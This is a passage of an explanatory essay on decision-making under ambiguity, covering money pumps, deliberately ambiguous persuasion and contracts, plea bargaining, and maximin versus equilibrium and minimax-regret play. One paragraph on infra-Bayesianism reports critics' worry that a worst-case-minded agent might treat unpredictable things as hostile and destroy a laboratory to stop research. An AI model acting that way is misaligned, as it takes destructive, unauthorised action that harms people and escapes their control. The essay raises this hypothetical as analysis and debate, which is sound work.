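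- Before the draw, he offers to exchange bet III for bet IV, which wins on black or yellow, for a fee of $3. Bet III guarantees her an average of $3.33. Bet IV guarantees $6.67, or $3.67 after the fee, so she pays.
- After the draw, he announces whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, he offers to change bet IV back into bet III for another $3. With yellow ruled out, the worst case is zero for bet IV and $3.33 for bet III, so she pays again.

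If the ball is yellow, both bets win, and she has paid $3 for nothing. If it isn't, she has paid $6 to get back the bet she started with.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own version has a single fee. The agent can take bet III for free or pay a small fee to choose between bets III and IV after the announcement. She pays because she plans to choose bet IV, but then chooses bet III. She would have been better off taking bet III for free, whatever the colour of the ball. Siniscalchi, who defends ambiguity aversion against most of their criticisms, agrees that this behaviour is irrational and blames the agent's failure to foresee her own choices.

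### Paying for silence

An agent who foresees her change of mind won't pay for a right that she will misuse, but she may pay not to learn something. Suppose she can choose between bets III and IV for free, either before the announcement or after it. If she chooses before, she takes bet IV, which guarantees $6.67. If she waits, she knows she will take bet III, which guarantees only $3.33 as judged before the announcement. She would therefore pay up to $3.33 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. A trader who has seen the ball could threaten to tell her and charge her for keeping quiet.

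Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who preferred not to look at free data should be embarrassed. Siniscalchi replies that the statistician doesn't dislike information. If she could bind herself to a plan, she could plan to ignore the data, so seeing it couldn't lower her guarantee. She refuses it only because she would lose control over her later choice.

He gives an example in which the information is useful. Without an announcement, the agent must choose between bet III and a bet on black alone, and the better of the two guarantees her $3.33. With the announcement, she can plan to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow and collect $10 if it is. This plan is equivalent to bet IV and guarantees $6.67, so the announcement raises her guarantee by $3.33 if she can bind herself to the plan. Otherwise, she will switch to red when she hears that the ball isn't yellow, and the announcement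 is worth nothing to her.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate part of this reply. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes, because he can't reason away a physical craving. But they argue that an agent invents her own way of handling ambiguity and can replace it if it makes her pay to stay ignorant. Siniscalchi answers that an agent who keeps these preferences after thinking them over has no reason to be ashamed of them. That may settle whether she is rational by her own standards, but she still loses money to the trader.

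### Keeping to the plan

The agent can also stop the money pump by carrying out her original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that sunk costs will then influence her choices. In their example, she can pay S dollars beforehand to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. If she doesn't pay, she gets nothing for a yellow ball. If the ball isn't yellow, she bets on red or black for $10, whether or not she paid.

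If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to bet on red, which guarantees $3.33. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on black, which guarantees $6.67 − S because black and yellow together have a known chance of 2/3. She therefore pays if S is below $3.33. At a price of $3 she pays and bets on black, while at $4 she declines and bets on red, even though she has the same information about the ball and the same two bets to choose from in both cases.

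As Siniscalchi points out, the cost affects only which plan she adopts. Even if S were zero, she would bet on black with the protection against yellow and on red without it. When she bets on black after paying, she is completing a bet whose overall odds she knows, not trying to recover the $3.

Theorists still have to explain what she believes when she bets on black. Hanany and Klibanoff proposed that she should discard the priors that would make her abandon her plan. When S is $3, this means ignoring every urn with fewer than 15 black balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that nothing she has learned rules those urns out, and Siniscalchi shares some of their unease. The objection is reasonable as a criticism of a theory of belief, but it doesn't give a trader a way to make money from her, because she refuses the second exchange.

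Two other replies try to narrow the objections to ambiguity models. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, argues that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objections don't apply to several of the newer models. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that an agent's plan covers only the situations she expects. If she didn't expect to hear only whether the ball was yellow, her earlier preference for bet IV was not a plan for that announcement, and she doesn't contradict herself by preferring bet III afterwards. Hill shows that if she did expect it, she can be consistent only if her beliefs have a form similar to rectangularity, and then she wouldn't have made the Ellsberg choices. He concludes that a consistent agent refuses information only if it would spoil other information she expected to receive.

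Hill's argument shows that the agent isn't inconsistent, but it doesn't protect her from the money pump, because the trader decides what to announce and can pick something she didn't expect.

### Rules that are vague on purpose

In these examples the urn was already ambiguous, but a designer can also create the ambiguity himself. *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2014) considers a designer who sets rules for a group of people and passes messages to them in a deliberately ambiguous way. If they are sensitive to ambiguity, he can achieve some outcomes that they would otherwise have prevented by misreporting what they know. An earlier working paper with the same title (Bose and Renou, 2011) shows that a monopolist can use this method to capture all of his customers' gains from trade, even if there was no ambiguity before he introduced it.

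A simple example shows how a seller can profit from vague rules. Half of a shop's customers value an item at $10 and half at $6. The seller can't tell them apart, and the item costs him nothing. His best single price is $6, which earns him $6 per customer. A price of $10 would earn an average of $5, because only half of the customers would buy.

Now the seller seals a slip of paper marked "red" or "blue" in an envelope. Customers may buy the item for $10 or name a colour. If the colour matches the slip, they buy the item for $6, and if it doesn't, they leave with nothing. Those who value the item at $6 lose nothing by naming a colour. Suppose they all do, half of them naming red and half blue. The seller then earns the same whichever colour is in the envelope, so nobody can work out the colour from his interests.

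A customer who values the item at $10 would gain $4 by naming the right colour. If she is an MEU agent and thinks the slip could be either colour, her worst-case gain is zero whichever colour she names. She therefore sees naming a colour as no better than paying $10, and the seller can make her prefer to pay by taking a cent off the price.

| Customers who value the item at $10 | The most they will pay to buy it outright | Seller's average earnings per customer |
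|---|---|---|
| Think each colour has an even chance | $8 | $5.50 |
| Use MEU and allow for either colour | $10 | $6.50 |

The envelope is therefore a bad idea if the customers maximise expected utility and a good one if they use MEU. But an MEU customer can defend herself by tossing a coin to choose the colour. This gives her an even chance of gaining $4 whatever is on the slip. That chance is worth $2, so she will refuse to pay more than $8 outright. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, note a similar result for contracts. In a model by Dütting and colleagues, an employer or other principal can gain by offering an ambiguous contract, but the whole gain disappears if the other party can hedge by randomising.

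### A report that nobody can read

Beauchêne, Li and Li (2019), in *Ambiguous Persuasion*, apply deliberate ambiguity to someone who controls what another person learns. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, explains their idea with a politician who wants a voter to keep the status quo whether or not a new policy would be better. The policy is equally likely to work or fail. The following payoffs to the voter fit Cheng's figures:

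| | Policy would work | Policy would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the new policy | +$200 | −$100 |
| Keep the status quo | $0 | $0 |

With no further information, the voter expects to gain $50 from the new policy and chooses it. She would keep the status quo only if she thought the policy had at least a two-thirds chance of failing.

The politician can commission a study and commit himself to how it will report. Without ambiguity, his best study always reports "doubtful" if the policy would fail. If the policy would work, the study reports "doubtful" half the time and "promising" the other half. The voter then sees "doubtful" 75% of the time. When she does, the chance that the policy would fail is exactly two-thirds, which leaves her indifferent between the policy and the status quo. If she resolves the tie in his favour, she keeps the status quo every time she sees "doubtful".

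With ambiguity, he can do better. He orders a perfectly accurate study that reports its result as A or B, and a draw from an urn of unknown composition, which nobody sees, decides which letter means that the policy would work. If the voter is an MEU agent who works out her worst case after seeing the letter, she fears that it means failure, whichever letter it is. The worst case for the new policy is now a loss of $100, so she always keeps the status quo. She learns nothing she can use from the report, and she loses the $50 that she would have expected if she had thrown it away unread.

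This is dilation again, but now someone has arranged it for his own benefit. As before, the voter can defend herself by deciding in advance to choose the new policy whichever letter she sees. She then expects $50 under either code, and no other plan guarantees a higher expected payoff.

Cheng proves that when both sides use MEU and the receiver keeps to her best plan, ambiguity never earns the sender more than the best unambiguous study would. The proof has three steps:

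- Let Π be the set of studies that the sender leaves possible, and let f be the receiver's best plan against that set. By the minimax theorem, f is also a best reply to some single study π in Π.
- The sender judges Π by his own worst case, so he values it at no more than what he would get if π were the actual study.
- He could have had that payoff by announcing π openly, because the receiver would have been willing to follow the same plan.

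Everything that an MEU sender gains in Beauchêne, Li and Li's model therefore comes from receivers who abandon their plans.

### A sender who minds ambiguity less

The second step of the proof fails if the sender cares less about ambiguity than the receiver does. The sender can then gain even if the receiver keeps to her plan. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a regulator who tests the health of banks and an investor who reads the result. The banks are equally likely to be weak or sound. The investor has three choices, labelled here as a defensive investment, a growth investment and speculation. Each cell in the table gives the regulator's payoff and then the investor's.

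| | Defensive | Growth | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks are weak | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
| Banks are sound | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

The regulator wants her to invest defensively when the banks are weak and for growth when they are sound. But if she were sure they were weak, she would speculate. To prevent this, he has to leave at least a one-in-five chance that the banks are sound when the test reports "weak".

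His best unambiguous test is accurate three-quarters of the time and reports "weak" regardless in the remaining quarter. Both players then expect 1.25. They would each expect 1.5 if the test were always accurate and the investor followed it, and 0.5 if it always reported "weak". So both would like the accurate test to be more likely, but she would then start to speculate after a "weak" result.

Suppose now that the regulator leaves the choice of test to an ambiguous process. Both players consider the accurate test 78% likely. He acts on that figure. She dislikes ambiguity, and in this model she shows it by giving extra weight to the test under which she earns less. With the degree of aversion that Cheng and colleagues use in the example, she divides each test's probability by her expected payoff from it plus 5:

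- Accurate test: 0.78/(1.5 + 5) = 0.12
- Uninformative test: 0.22/(0.5 + 5) = 0.04

The accurate test accounts for 0.12 of the total 0.16, so the investor acts as though it were 75% likely and follows the advice. The regulator expects 1.28 instead of 1.25. The investor also does slightly better, even after allowing for her dislike of the ambiguity.

He has used her aversion to influence her, but she hasn't lost by it. Cheng and colleagues show that a receiver who keeps to her plan is never worse off with ambiguous communication than with none, while one who reconsiders can be, like the voter. They also find that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity when a receiver who keeps to her plan has only two actions, as the voter does, or when he privately knows how the ambiguity will resolve before he commits himself. For example, a regulator who already knew which test would run would do no better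 than with his best unambiguous test.

### Do people fall for ambiguous messages?

Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, tested this on 119 participants in Mannheim and Düsseldorf. A computer drew a number between 0 and 100, and participants earned more the closer their guess was. They saw a star if the number was below 50. Otherwise they saw an X or a hash sign, one meaning that the number was between 50 and a known threshold c, and the other that it was between c and 100. The colour of a ball drawn from an urn determined which sign meant which, and some participants knew nothing about the mix of colours in the urn.

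The best plan is to guess 75 after either sign. When the number is above 50, this gives an average error of 12.5 whatever is in the urn. But an MEU participant who works out the worst case after seeing a sign hedges between its two possible meanings. If c is 96, she gives the range from 96 to 100 almost as much weight as the much wider range from 50 to 96. She guesses 83.9, and her average error rises to 14.1. If c is 54, she guesses 66.1.

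Kellner and colleagues concentrated on the 48% of participants who were good at updating when there was no ambiguity. They also allowed for the tendency to guess near any number shown on the screen. Among ambiguity-averse participants who faced the unknown urn, guesses rose by 0.126 for each point that the threshold c increased. That is a rise of about 5 points as c goes from 54 to 96, whereas MEU predicts 18. The effect is statistically significant, but it isn't clear that ambiguity caused it. When participants knew that the urn was half red and half blue, the corresponding figure was 0.096, which isn't far from 0.126, although it isn't significantly different from zero.

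Kellner and colleagues suggest that some of the ambiguity-averse participants may have kept to their original plan. Evidence from other experiments is mixed on how common this is. Cheng reports that Shishkin and Ortoleva gave people a message like the politician's unreadable report in 2019, and that most of them behaved like the voter who keeps to her plan. But Kellner and colleagues cite two studies in which people's updating was hard to reconcile with keeping to a plan, and another in which people preferred to avoid such messages. In Kellner and colleagues' own experiment, the sender was a computer with nothing to gain. People might be more sceptical of a cryptic message if they knew that its author wanted to influence them.

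### Plea bargaining

Uzi Segal and Alex Stein (2006), in *Ambiguity Aversion and the Criminal Process*, argue that prosecutors already exploit defendants' ambiguity aversion. A defendant usually faces a single trial and can't reliably estimate her chance of conviction. A prosecutor handles many trials and cares about his overall conviction rate, so unknown odds in any one case bother him much less. He can use this difference to obtain harsh plea bargains.

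Suppose a conviction would mean ten years in prison. The defendant thinks her chance of conviction is between 30% and 70%, and the prosecutor puts it at 50%. By his estimate, she would serve an average of five years if she went to trial. Her worst case is an average of seven, so she will accept an offer of six and a half. He might even keep her range wide by disclosing as little of his evidence as the law allows.

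A harsh plea bargain doesn't prove that a prosecutor has exploited a defendant's ambiguity aversion. A defendant who dreads a ten-year sentence more than twice as much as a five-year one would accept more than five years to avoid a trial with a known 50% chance of ten. Her lawyer may also have seen enough similar trials to narrow the range of plausible odds. And if the prosecutor knows how strong his case is, a lenient offer may signal a weak one, so she should take the offer into account before settling on a worst case.

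### Caution that a designer can't use

A designer who knows an agent's rule can predict her choices, but he can't use this to push her below her security level if she chooses one policy for the whole encounter, covering every offer and announcement he could make, and follows it. Her security level already accounts for what he would do if he knew her policy.

She can respond to the trader's two exchanges with one of three policies. Keeping bet III has a security level of $3.33. Paying for bet IV and then refusing to change back has a security level of $3.67. Accepting both exchanges has a security level of −$2.67, because if the urn holds 60 black balls she pays $6 in fees for a one-third chance of $10. She will choose the second policy, and a trader who knows this can collect only one fee, for a bet that she has good reason to want.

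If she can always refuse to trade, she can guarantee herself at least what she started with. But refusing is safe only if the designer doesn't want her to refuse. Bewley's rule of staying with the status quo when in doubt would protect her from the trader, but it would not protect the voter from a politician who wants the status quo and can create as much doubt as he needs. A customer in the shop who walks away from anything unclear will also miss the $2 she could have guaranteed herself by tossing a coin.

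Guarding against something the designer can't change also doesn't help. When a hostile opponent fills an urn, the agent's worst case is a good forecast. But a prosecutor can't raise the chance of conviction to 70% just because the defendant has refused his offer. If the true chance is 50%, she accepts an extra year and a half to guard against something he couldn't have done, and he can get the same concession from the next defendant who reasons as she does.

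## When does worst-case caution cost more than it saves?

The defendant's caution is wasted because the prosecutor can't change her odds. More generally, worst-case caution is a good defence against a designer only if four conditions hold:

- His interests oppose the agent's, so he gains when she loses.
- He can affect the odds she faces or the offers she receives.
- He can foresee her policy well enough to use it against her.
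- She has an option whose worst case is tolerable.

In the single bet on Ellsberg's urn, the person who fills the urn pays the chooser's winnings, decides how many black balls to put in and can guess which colour she will back, but he can't remove the 30 red balls. Without them, she would have no safe bet. If any of the first three conditions failed, red would still guarantee her a 1/3 chance of winning, but she might be giving up a better bet to get it.

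### An indifferent Nature

Early critics of maximin concentrated on problems with no opponent. Sniedovich reproduces a 1951 example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which the payoffs can be read as dollars. An action's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the action's own payoff.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
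| Action A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Action B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 |

Maximin selects B. Randomising doesn't help, because any chance of choosing A lowers the expected payoff in state 2. So the agent gives up a possible $99 to avoid losing $1, even though A has the higher expected payoff whenever state 1 is more than 1% likely. B would be the right choice if an opponent picked the state and had to pay the agent, since the opponent would pick state 2. But Arrow objected that "No such motive can be ascribed to Nature."

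He added that no amount of evidence would change the choice. Suppose the agent has a test that identifies the state correctly 99% of the time, and she plans to choose A if it indicates state 1 and B otherwise. Her expected payoff is $99.01 in state 1 and $0.99 in state 2. Always choosing B guarantees her $1. Under maximin, she would therefore ignore this test and any other that could mistake state 2 for state 1.

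Savage made the same complaint in 1951, as quoted in Charles Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He called the maximin rule "ultrapessimistic" and thought it absurd that someone could have a great deal of relevant data and still act as if completely ignorant. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves in general that if a new policy might turn out no better than the status quo, then keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin rule for the policymaker.

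Savage instead proposed choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, a rule known as minimax regret. In Arrow's example, this selects A, or a mixture that puts 99% on A if the agent can randomise. By 1961 Savage was calling the original rule "an acknowledged failure" as a general basis for statistics. His objection is strong when nobody is choosing the state, but it doesn't apply when an opponent would choose state 2.

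Some of maximin's apparent pessimism comes from forbidding the agent to randomise. Sniedovich gives an example with ten scenarios, in which one option always pays 3. Three others average about 450, but each pays only 0, 1 or 2 in one bad scenario. Maximin selects the sure 3. In models of this type, Sniedovich explains, Nature responds after seeing the agent's decision. If the agent can choose between two of the risky options by tossing a fair coin that Nature can't foresee, her expected payoff is at least 100 in every scenario, because the two options have different bad scenarios. Maximin then favours the coin toss over the sure 3.

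In another of his examples, a decision maker has to protect a public facility from natural disasters. One project costs $6 million and prevents all damage in four of five scenarios, but leaves $7 million of damage in the fifth. Another costs $12 million and prevents all damage in every scenario. Minimax selects the second because its maximum cost is lower, $12 million against $13 million. But its average cost is lower only if the fifth scenario has more than a 6/7 chance of occurring. Such a high probability would be extraordinary for a natural disaster such as a flood, though reasonable if a saboteur could choose which scenario occurred.

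### Enemies who can't act or can't predict

An opponent may want the agent to lose but have no way to influence the outcome. Suppose a machine filled the 90-ball urn, and the chooser has watched 100 draws, with replacement, of which 40 were black. She can now bet $100 on red or black against a man who has just arrived and would have to pay her if she won. Black has roughly a 40% chance, so betting on red would win her about $6.67 less on average. But if her set of priors includes every urn she can't rule out, all she has learned about the black balls is that there is at least one. Her worst-case chance for black is then 1/90, below the 1/3 chance of red, so she bets on red.

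The man's hostility doesn't matter here, because he can't touch the urn. If he could refill it before the bet, the earlier draws would not be evidence of what it now holds, and red would be the right choice. His offers can't harm her either if he has to let her bet on any colour at fixed prices.

An enemy who controls the odds may still be bad at predicting what the agent will do. In the cup game, where the prize is worth $1 on the left and $3 on the right, suppose the hider doesn't think about the chooser and uses each cup half the time. Lifting the right cup then earns her $1.50 on average. The maximin policy averages 75 cents against every hider, so here it gives up half of what she could have won. Lifting the right cup is still the better policy unless the chance that the hider will foresee it and use the left is more than half.

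People can often find such weaknesses. *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) cites experiments in which people generally managed to exploit computers that randomised with fixed probabilities other than the equilibrium ones. A maximin player in a game like the cup game would have earned no more against these computers than against perfect opponents.

### Partly shared interests

Caution could cost the chooser 33 cents when a friendly filler wanted her to win. The best choice is less clear when the players' interests only partly conflict. A maximin strategy is also an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game, but in other games the two can differ even when they have the same expected payoff.

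*Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (Aumann and Maschler, 1972) discusses a game of this kind. The version below, from *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014), is strategically equivalent. Alfa chooses the row and Beta chooses the column. Each cell gives Alfa's payoff, then Beta's.

| | Beta plays A | Beta plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Alfa plays A | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Alfa plays B | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, Alfa plays A three-quarters of the time and Beta plays A half the time, which gives Alfa an expected payoff of 3 and Beta 4. But each can guarantee that same payoff whatever the other does, Alfa by playing A half the time and Beta by playing A a quarter of the time.

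The case for maximin is that the equilibrium strategies carry a risk for no gain. Alfa's equilibrium strategy earns 3 only if Beta plays hers. If she uses her maximin strategy, he expects 2.5, and if she always plays B, he expects 2. The game theorist John Harsanyi held in 1966 that players in such games should use their maximin strategies. Ismail reports that Aumann and Maschler didn't know what to recommend but thought maximin seemed preferable. Aumann was firmer in 1985, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted in Hargreaves Heap and Seven, *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, 2026).

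The argument for equilibrium is that two maximin players would each have a reason to switch strategies. Alfa can get an expected payoff of 4 by playing B if he thinks Beta will use her maximin strategy, and Beta can get an expected payoff of 7 by playing A if she thinks Alfa will use his. If both switch, Beta gets 13 and Alfa gets 1, which is two-thirds less than he could have guaranteed. The equilibrium is the only pair of strategies that neither player would want to change after working out what the other will do.

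This is an objection to maximin as a prediction of what two clever players will do. It is a less convincing objection to maximin as advice to Alfa, who gets his 3 whether or not Beta has predicted him. In experiments, neither theory predicts behaviour very well. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two games in which the maximin strategy differs from the equilibrium strategy but guarantees the same payoff that players would expect in equilibrium. Neither kind of strategy accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game.

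Shachat and colleagues used a simpler game, in which each player can take a safe 1 or gamble on getting 2 or nothing. In equilibrium, both players gamble half the time and earn 1 on average. After 23 rounds, a computer secretly replaced each person's opponent and played the equilibrium strategy, so gambling and playing safe paid the same on average. In the last 100 of 200 rounds, ten of the 15 people in one role and six of the 15 in the other gambled significantly less than half the time. Many people seem to prefer a guarantee when it doesn't lower their average payoff.

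In Ismail's version of the Aumann–Maschler game, though, both players could do better than their guarantees. If Beta always played A and Alfa played A 60% of the time, Alfa would average 3.4 and Beta 5.8. But Alfa would be tempted to play A every time, which would give him 5 and her 1. Eilon (1973) concludes in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* that players need restraint and co-operation to improve on the maximin payoffs. If Alfa and Beta can enforce an agreement, they miss out on these gains by playing cautiously.

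### A threat that would hurt the person making it

Ismail shows that a small change to the same game makes maximin look much worse. Each player gets a third option, opting out, which always pays 0. A player who stays in when the other opts out loses a cent.

| | Beta plays A | Beta plays B | Beta opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfa plays A | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −0.01, 0 |
| Alfa plays B | 1, 13 | 5, 1 | −0.01, 0 |
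| Alfa opts out | 0, −0.01 | 0, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

The best guarantee is now 0, so under maximin both players opt out. Alfa gives up an expected 3 to avoid losing a cent. If he kept playing A half the time, Beta could inflict that loss only by opting out herself, which would lose her at least 3. A zero-sum opponent would opt out if that hurt him most, but Beta cares about her own payoff.

The fear has some basis, because a player who expects the other to opt out can't gain by staying in. But Alfa should consider what Beta would gain from hurting him, and maximin ignores her payoffs. Ismail proposes taking the worst case only over changes of strategy that would benefit the other player.

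### When two cautious players do better

Overlapping interests don't always make caution expensive. Hargreaves Heap and Seven looked for games in which two maximin players earn more than two equilibrium players. The payoffs in their first example, from Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| Y | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| Z | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

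In the only equilibrium, each player chooses X half the time and Y and Z a quarter of the time each, and expects a payoff of 5.75. The maximin strategy never uses X, which does well against Y but leaves a player with nothing against Z. It chooses Y five-eighths of the time and Z the rest of the time. This guarantees an expected payoff of 5.5, but two players who both use it expect 6.125 each. If a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player expects 5.75 and the equilibrium player expects 5.625.

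Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that whenever each player has at least two actions and at least one player has three or more, there are games in which mutual maximin beats every equilibrium for both players. In these games, it still does after any sufficiently small change in the payoffs. No such games exist when each player has only two actions. Among symmetric games with three actions and ranked payoffs, they find that neither maximin nor equilibrium play is better on balance.

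These comparisons are with equilibrium play, but an agent who knew her opponent could do better than that. If she knew the other player was using maximin in this game, she could always choose Y and expect 7.625. So even where caution does better than equilibrium play, an agent who can predict a partly friendly opponent still gives up some payoff by being cautious.

### Equal ignorance

In *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable* (2010, updated from his 2006 essay), Zeckhauser argues that investors are too timid when the seller knows no more than they do. He also argues that some of the best investments have odds that nobody can calculate.

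His opening example is the economist David Ricardo, who bought British government bonds four days before the Battle of Waterloo. Ricardo had no basis for calculating Napoleon's chances. But he had few competitors, the seller was eager, and he stood to gain much more from a British victory than he would lose from a defeat. He allegedly made £1 million, about half his fortune at death.

A simple calculation shows why the seller's knowledge matters so much. Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either ten times its price or a tenth of it. An investor breaks even if the better result has a 1/11 chance, or about 9%. If her set of priors includes a chance of 5%, MEU tells her to refuse. Now suppose that she would call the two results equally likely before hearing any offer, and that the seller knows the result with probability k. An informed seller offers the asset only if it will lose value,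 while an uninformed one offers it either way. The chance of the better result, given the offer, is:

(1 − k)/(2 − k)

The chance of the better result is above 1/11 as long as k, the probability that the seller knows the result, is below 90%. So the investor should buy unless she is nearly sure that the seller knows. If the asset could only gain 20% or lose 10%, the better result would need more than a 1/3 chance, and she should refuse once k exceeds 50%. An investor who avoids both assets because she can't calculate the odds makes a much bigger mistake with the first.

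Zeckhauser points out that unknown odds also drive away competitors, which can lower an investment's price. Professional speculators like past data, and many investors fear blame if an unusual investment fails. He compares them to an engineer in an unknowable world whose bridges never fall down, which means the engineer must be building them too strong. The fear of blame fits Trautmann and colleagues' finding that people take unknown odds more readily when nobody can judge the result.

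Zeckhauser's evidence consists mostly of stories about successful investors, and readers hear less about those who made similar bets and lost. The calculation above also depends on the two results being equally likely, and he accepts that returns need not be symmetric in this way. Judging what the other side knows also takes skill. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that Warren Buffett, who has profited from other people's caution, may be better than most at telling when someone can manipulate the odds.

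### When every worst case is the same

Maximin can't help an agent choose when all her options have the same worst case. If the urn held only black and yellow balls, and a hostile filler could change them after seeing her bet, neither colour would guarantee her anything. Sniedovich notes a similar difficulty in problems with minimum requirements, such as designing a bridge that must not collapse. If no option meets the requirements in every scenario, maximin has no solution, even if one option fails in a single scenario and another in nearly all of them.

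An agent can create this problem for herself by making her set of priors too wide. If C contains every distribution, it includes the distributions that make each state certain. The MEU formula then becomes:

V(f) = min over s of u(f(s))

Suppose someone compares choices only by their worst outcomes, however unlikely, and cares only about surviving a car journey. She could die with or without a seat belt, so she values both choices equally. The same problem arises in statistics. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) points out that maximin can count every decision rule as optimal, and finds that minimax regret can too when the aim is to improve a quantile, such as the median outcome, rather than the average.

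A slightly smaller set is enough to restore some guidance. Suppose the agent has a best estimate P but thinks that it may be wrong. Her set contains every mixture of P, with weight 1 − ε, and any other distribution, with weight ε. The value of an act is then:

V(f) = (1 − ε) × E_P[u(f)] + ε × min over s of u(f(s))

The second term is the same with and without the seat belt, so she wears it for any ε below 1. However, her choice now depends entirely on P, the estimate she didn't trust. In Ellsberg's urn, the rules narrow the set without an estimate. Whoever fills the urn can't remove the red balls, so red has a better worst case.

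Critics of infra-Bayesianism worry that an agent which prepares for the worst will treat anything it can't predict as hostile. It would see a computer's random number generator as an enemy choosing each number to hurt it. If the agent understood all of physics except one particle, it would assume that the particle was working against it, and might destroy a laboratory to stop anyone from studying the particle on an insecure computer.

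An infra-Bayesian agent can start with some hypotheses that treat the digits as random, so it doesn't have to begin by allowing for everything and slowly rule things out. Suppose it gives 90% to the hypothesis that each digit is a fair random choice between 0 and 1, and 10% to the hypothesis that the digits could be anything. It is offered a bet that costs 50 cents and pays $1.20 if the next digit is 1. The bet is worth 60 cents under the first hypothesis and, in the worst case, nothing under the second. That makes it worth 54 cents overall, so the agent accepts.

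The reply works for this agent, but the agent would refuse the same bet if it assigned randomness a probability below 5/6. An agent that assigns nearly all its probability to the hypothesis that anything could happen would still behave much as the critics fear.

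## How should an agent act when the other side may or may not be hostile?

The infra-Bayesian agent accepted the bet on the next digit only if it was more than five-sixths sure that the digits were random. That cut-off is one case of a simple rule. Suppose an agent can take a known even chance of winning $1, or bet the same stake on an unknown urn that pays a premium m, so that she wins 1 + m dollars. With probability q the filler is hostile, foresees her bet and makes it lose. Otherwise she has an even chance. If she is risk neutral, she should choose the unknown urn when:

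½ × (1 − q) × (1 + m) > ½, which means q < m/(1 + m)

For a premium of 10%, the agent should accept the bet if q, the probability that the other side is hostile, is below 1/11, or about 9%. For the 2% premium that Baillon, Halevy and Li paid on their unknown bag, the limit is just under 2%. If the prize is twice as large, the limit is 50%.

The rule is for an agent whose bet can be foreseen by whoever fills the urn. If she can choose her colour by tossing a coin, as Raiffa suggested, she doesn't need to estimate q.

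### Why hostility is hard to estimate

A hostile filler can behave like an honest one until he has more to gain by cheating. Suppose one filler in ten is hostile. If hostile fillers cheated every time, a single win would prove that the agent had met an honest one. But if they play fair for small stakes and wait for a large bet to cheat, both kinds behave identically in the small rounds, so after 100 of those rounds the agent's estimate of the chance that her filler is hostile is still 10%.

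A hostile filler can also disguise himself through his offers. Suppose 80% of honest fillers offer a premium of 10% and the rest offer 50%. The agent's limit for q is then 9% at the lower premium and 33% at the higher one.

| What hostile fillers offer | q after a 10% premium | q after a 50% premium | Offers she should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0% | 36% | Only the 10% premium |
| Always 10% | 12% | 0% | Only the 50% premium |
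| Each half the time | 6% | 22% | Both |

If hostile fillers always made the same offer, she would learn to refuse it. They vary their offers instead, and so beat her every time they meet. She is still right to accept, because she gains more from honest fillers than she loses to hostile ones. A hostile filler will make whatever offer she is likely to accept, so q depends partly on her own rule.

### Limiting the amount at risk

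An agent who doesn't trust any estimate of q can decide instead how much of her guarantee she is willing to give up. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed this as a compromise between Wald's minimax rule and a prior guessed from experience. Stated for payoffs, their rule is to choose the policy a that has the highest expected payoff under the guessed prior π, among those whose security level is close enough to the best guarantee v:

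maximise u(a, π) subject to s(a) ≥ v − ε

The allowance ε is the most exploitability the agent will accept. If ε is zero, she must use a maximin policy, and if it is large enough, she acts as an ordinary Bayesian. Statisticians call the policy in between a restricted Bayes solution.

In the cup game, the prize is worth $1 on the left and $3 on the right, and the most the chooser can guarantee herself, v, is 75 cents. Suppose she thinks the hider picks a cup by tossing a coin. With an allowance ε of 10 cents, she lifts the left cup 65% of the time instead of 75%. This lowers her guaranteed payoff from 75 cents to 65 and raises her expected payoff from 75 cents to 85. If she instead thinks he uses the left cup 80% of the time, the same allowance raises her expected payoff by less than a cent. The rule uses the full allowance in both cases, so she should calculate the expected gain before choosing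 ε.

Savage's minimax regret rule can be applied without a prior or an allowance. If the chooser lifts the left cup with probability p, her expected regret is 1 − p when the prize is on the left and 3p when it is on the right. She minimises the larger of the two by choosing p = 1/4.

| Policy | Chance of lifting left | Guaranteed payoff | Expected payoff if the hider tosses a coin | Largest regret |
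|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 75% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $2.25 |
| Restricted Bayes, 10-cent allowance | 65% | $0.65 | $0.85 | $1.95 |
| Minimax regret | 25% | $0.25 | $1.25 | $0.75 |
| Best reply to a coin-tosser | 0% | $0 | $1.50 | $1.00 |

Minimax regret favours the right cup because missing $3 would cause the greater regret. It suits someone who worries about passing up good opportunities from people who mean her no harm. It is a poor defence against a hider who knows her policy, since he can limit her to a third of what maximin guarantees.

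### What the worst case would cost the opponent

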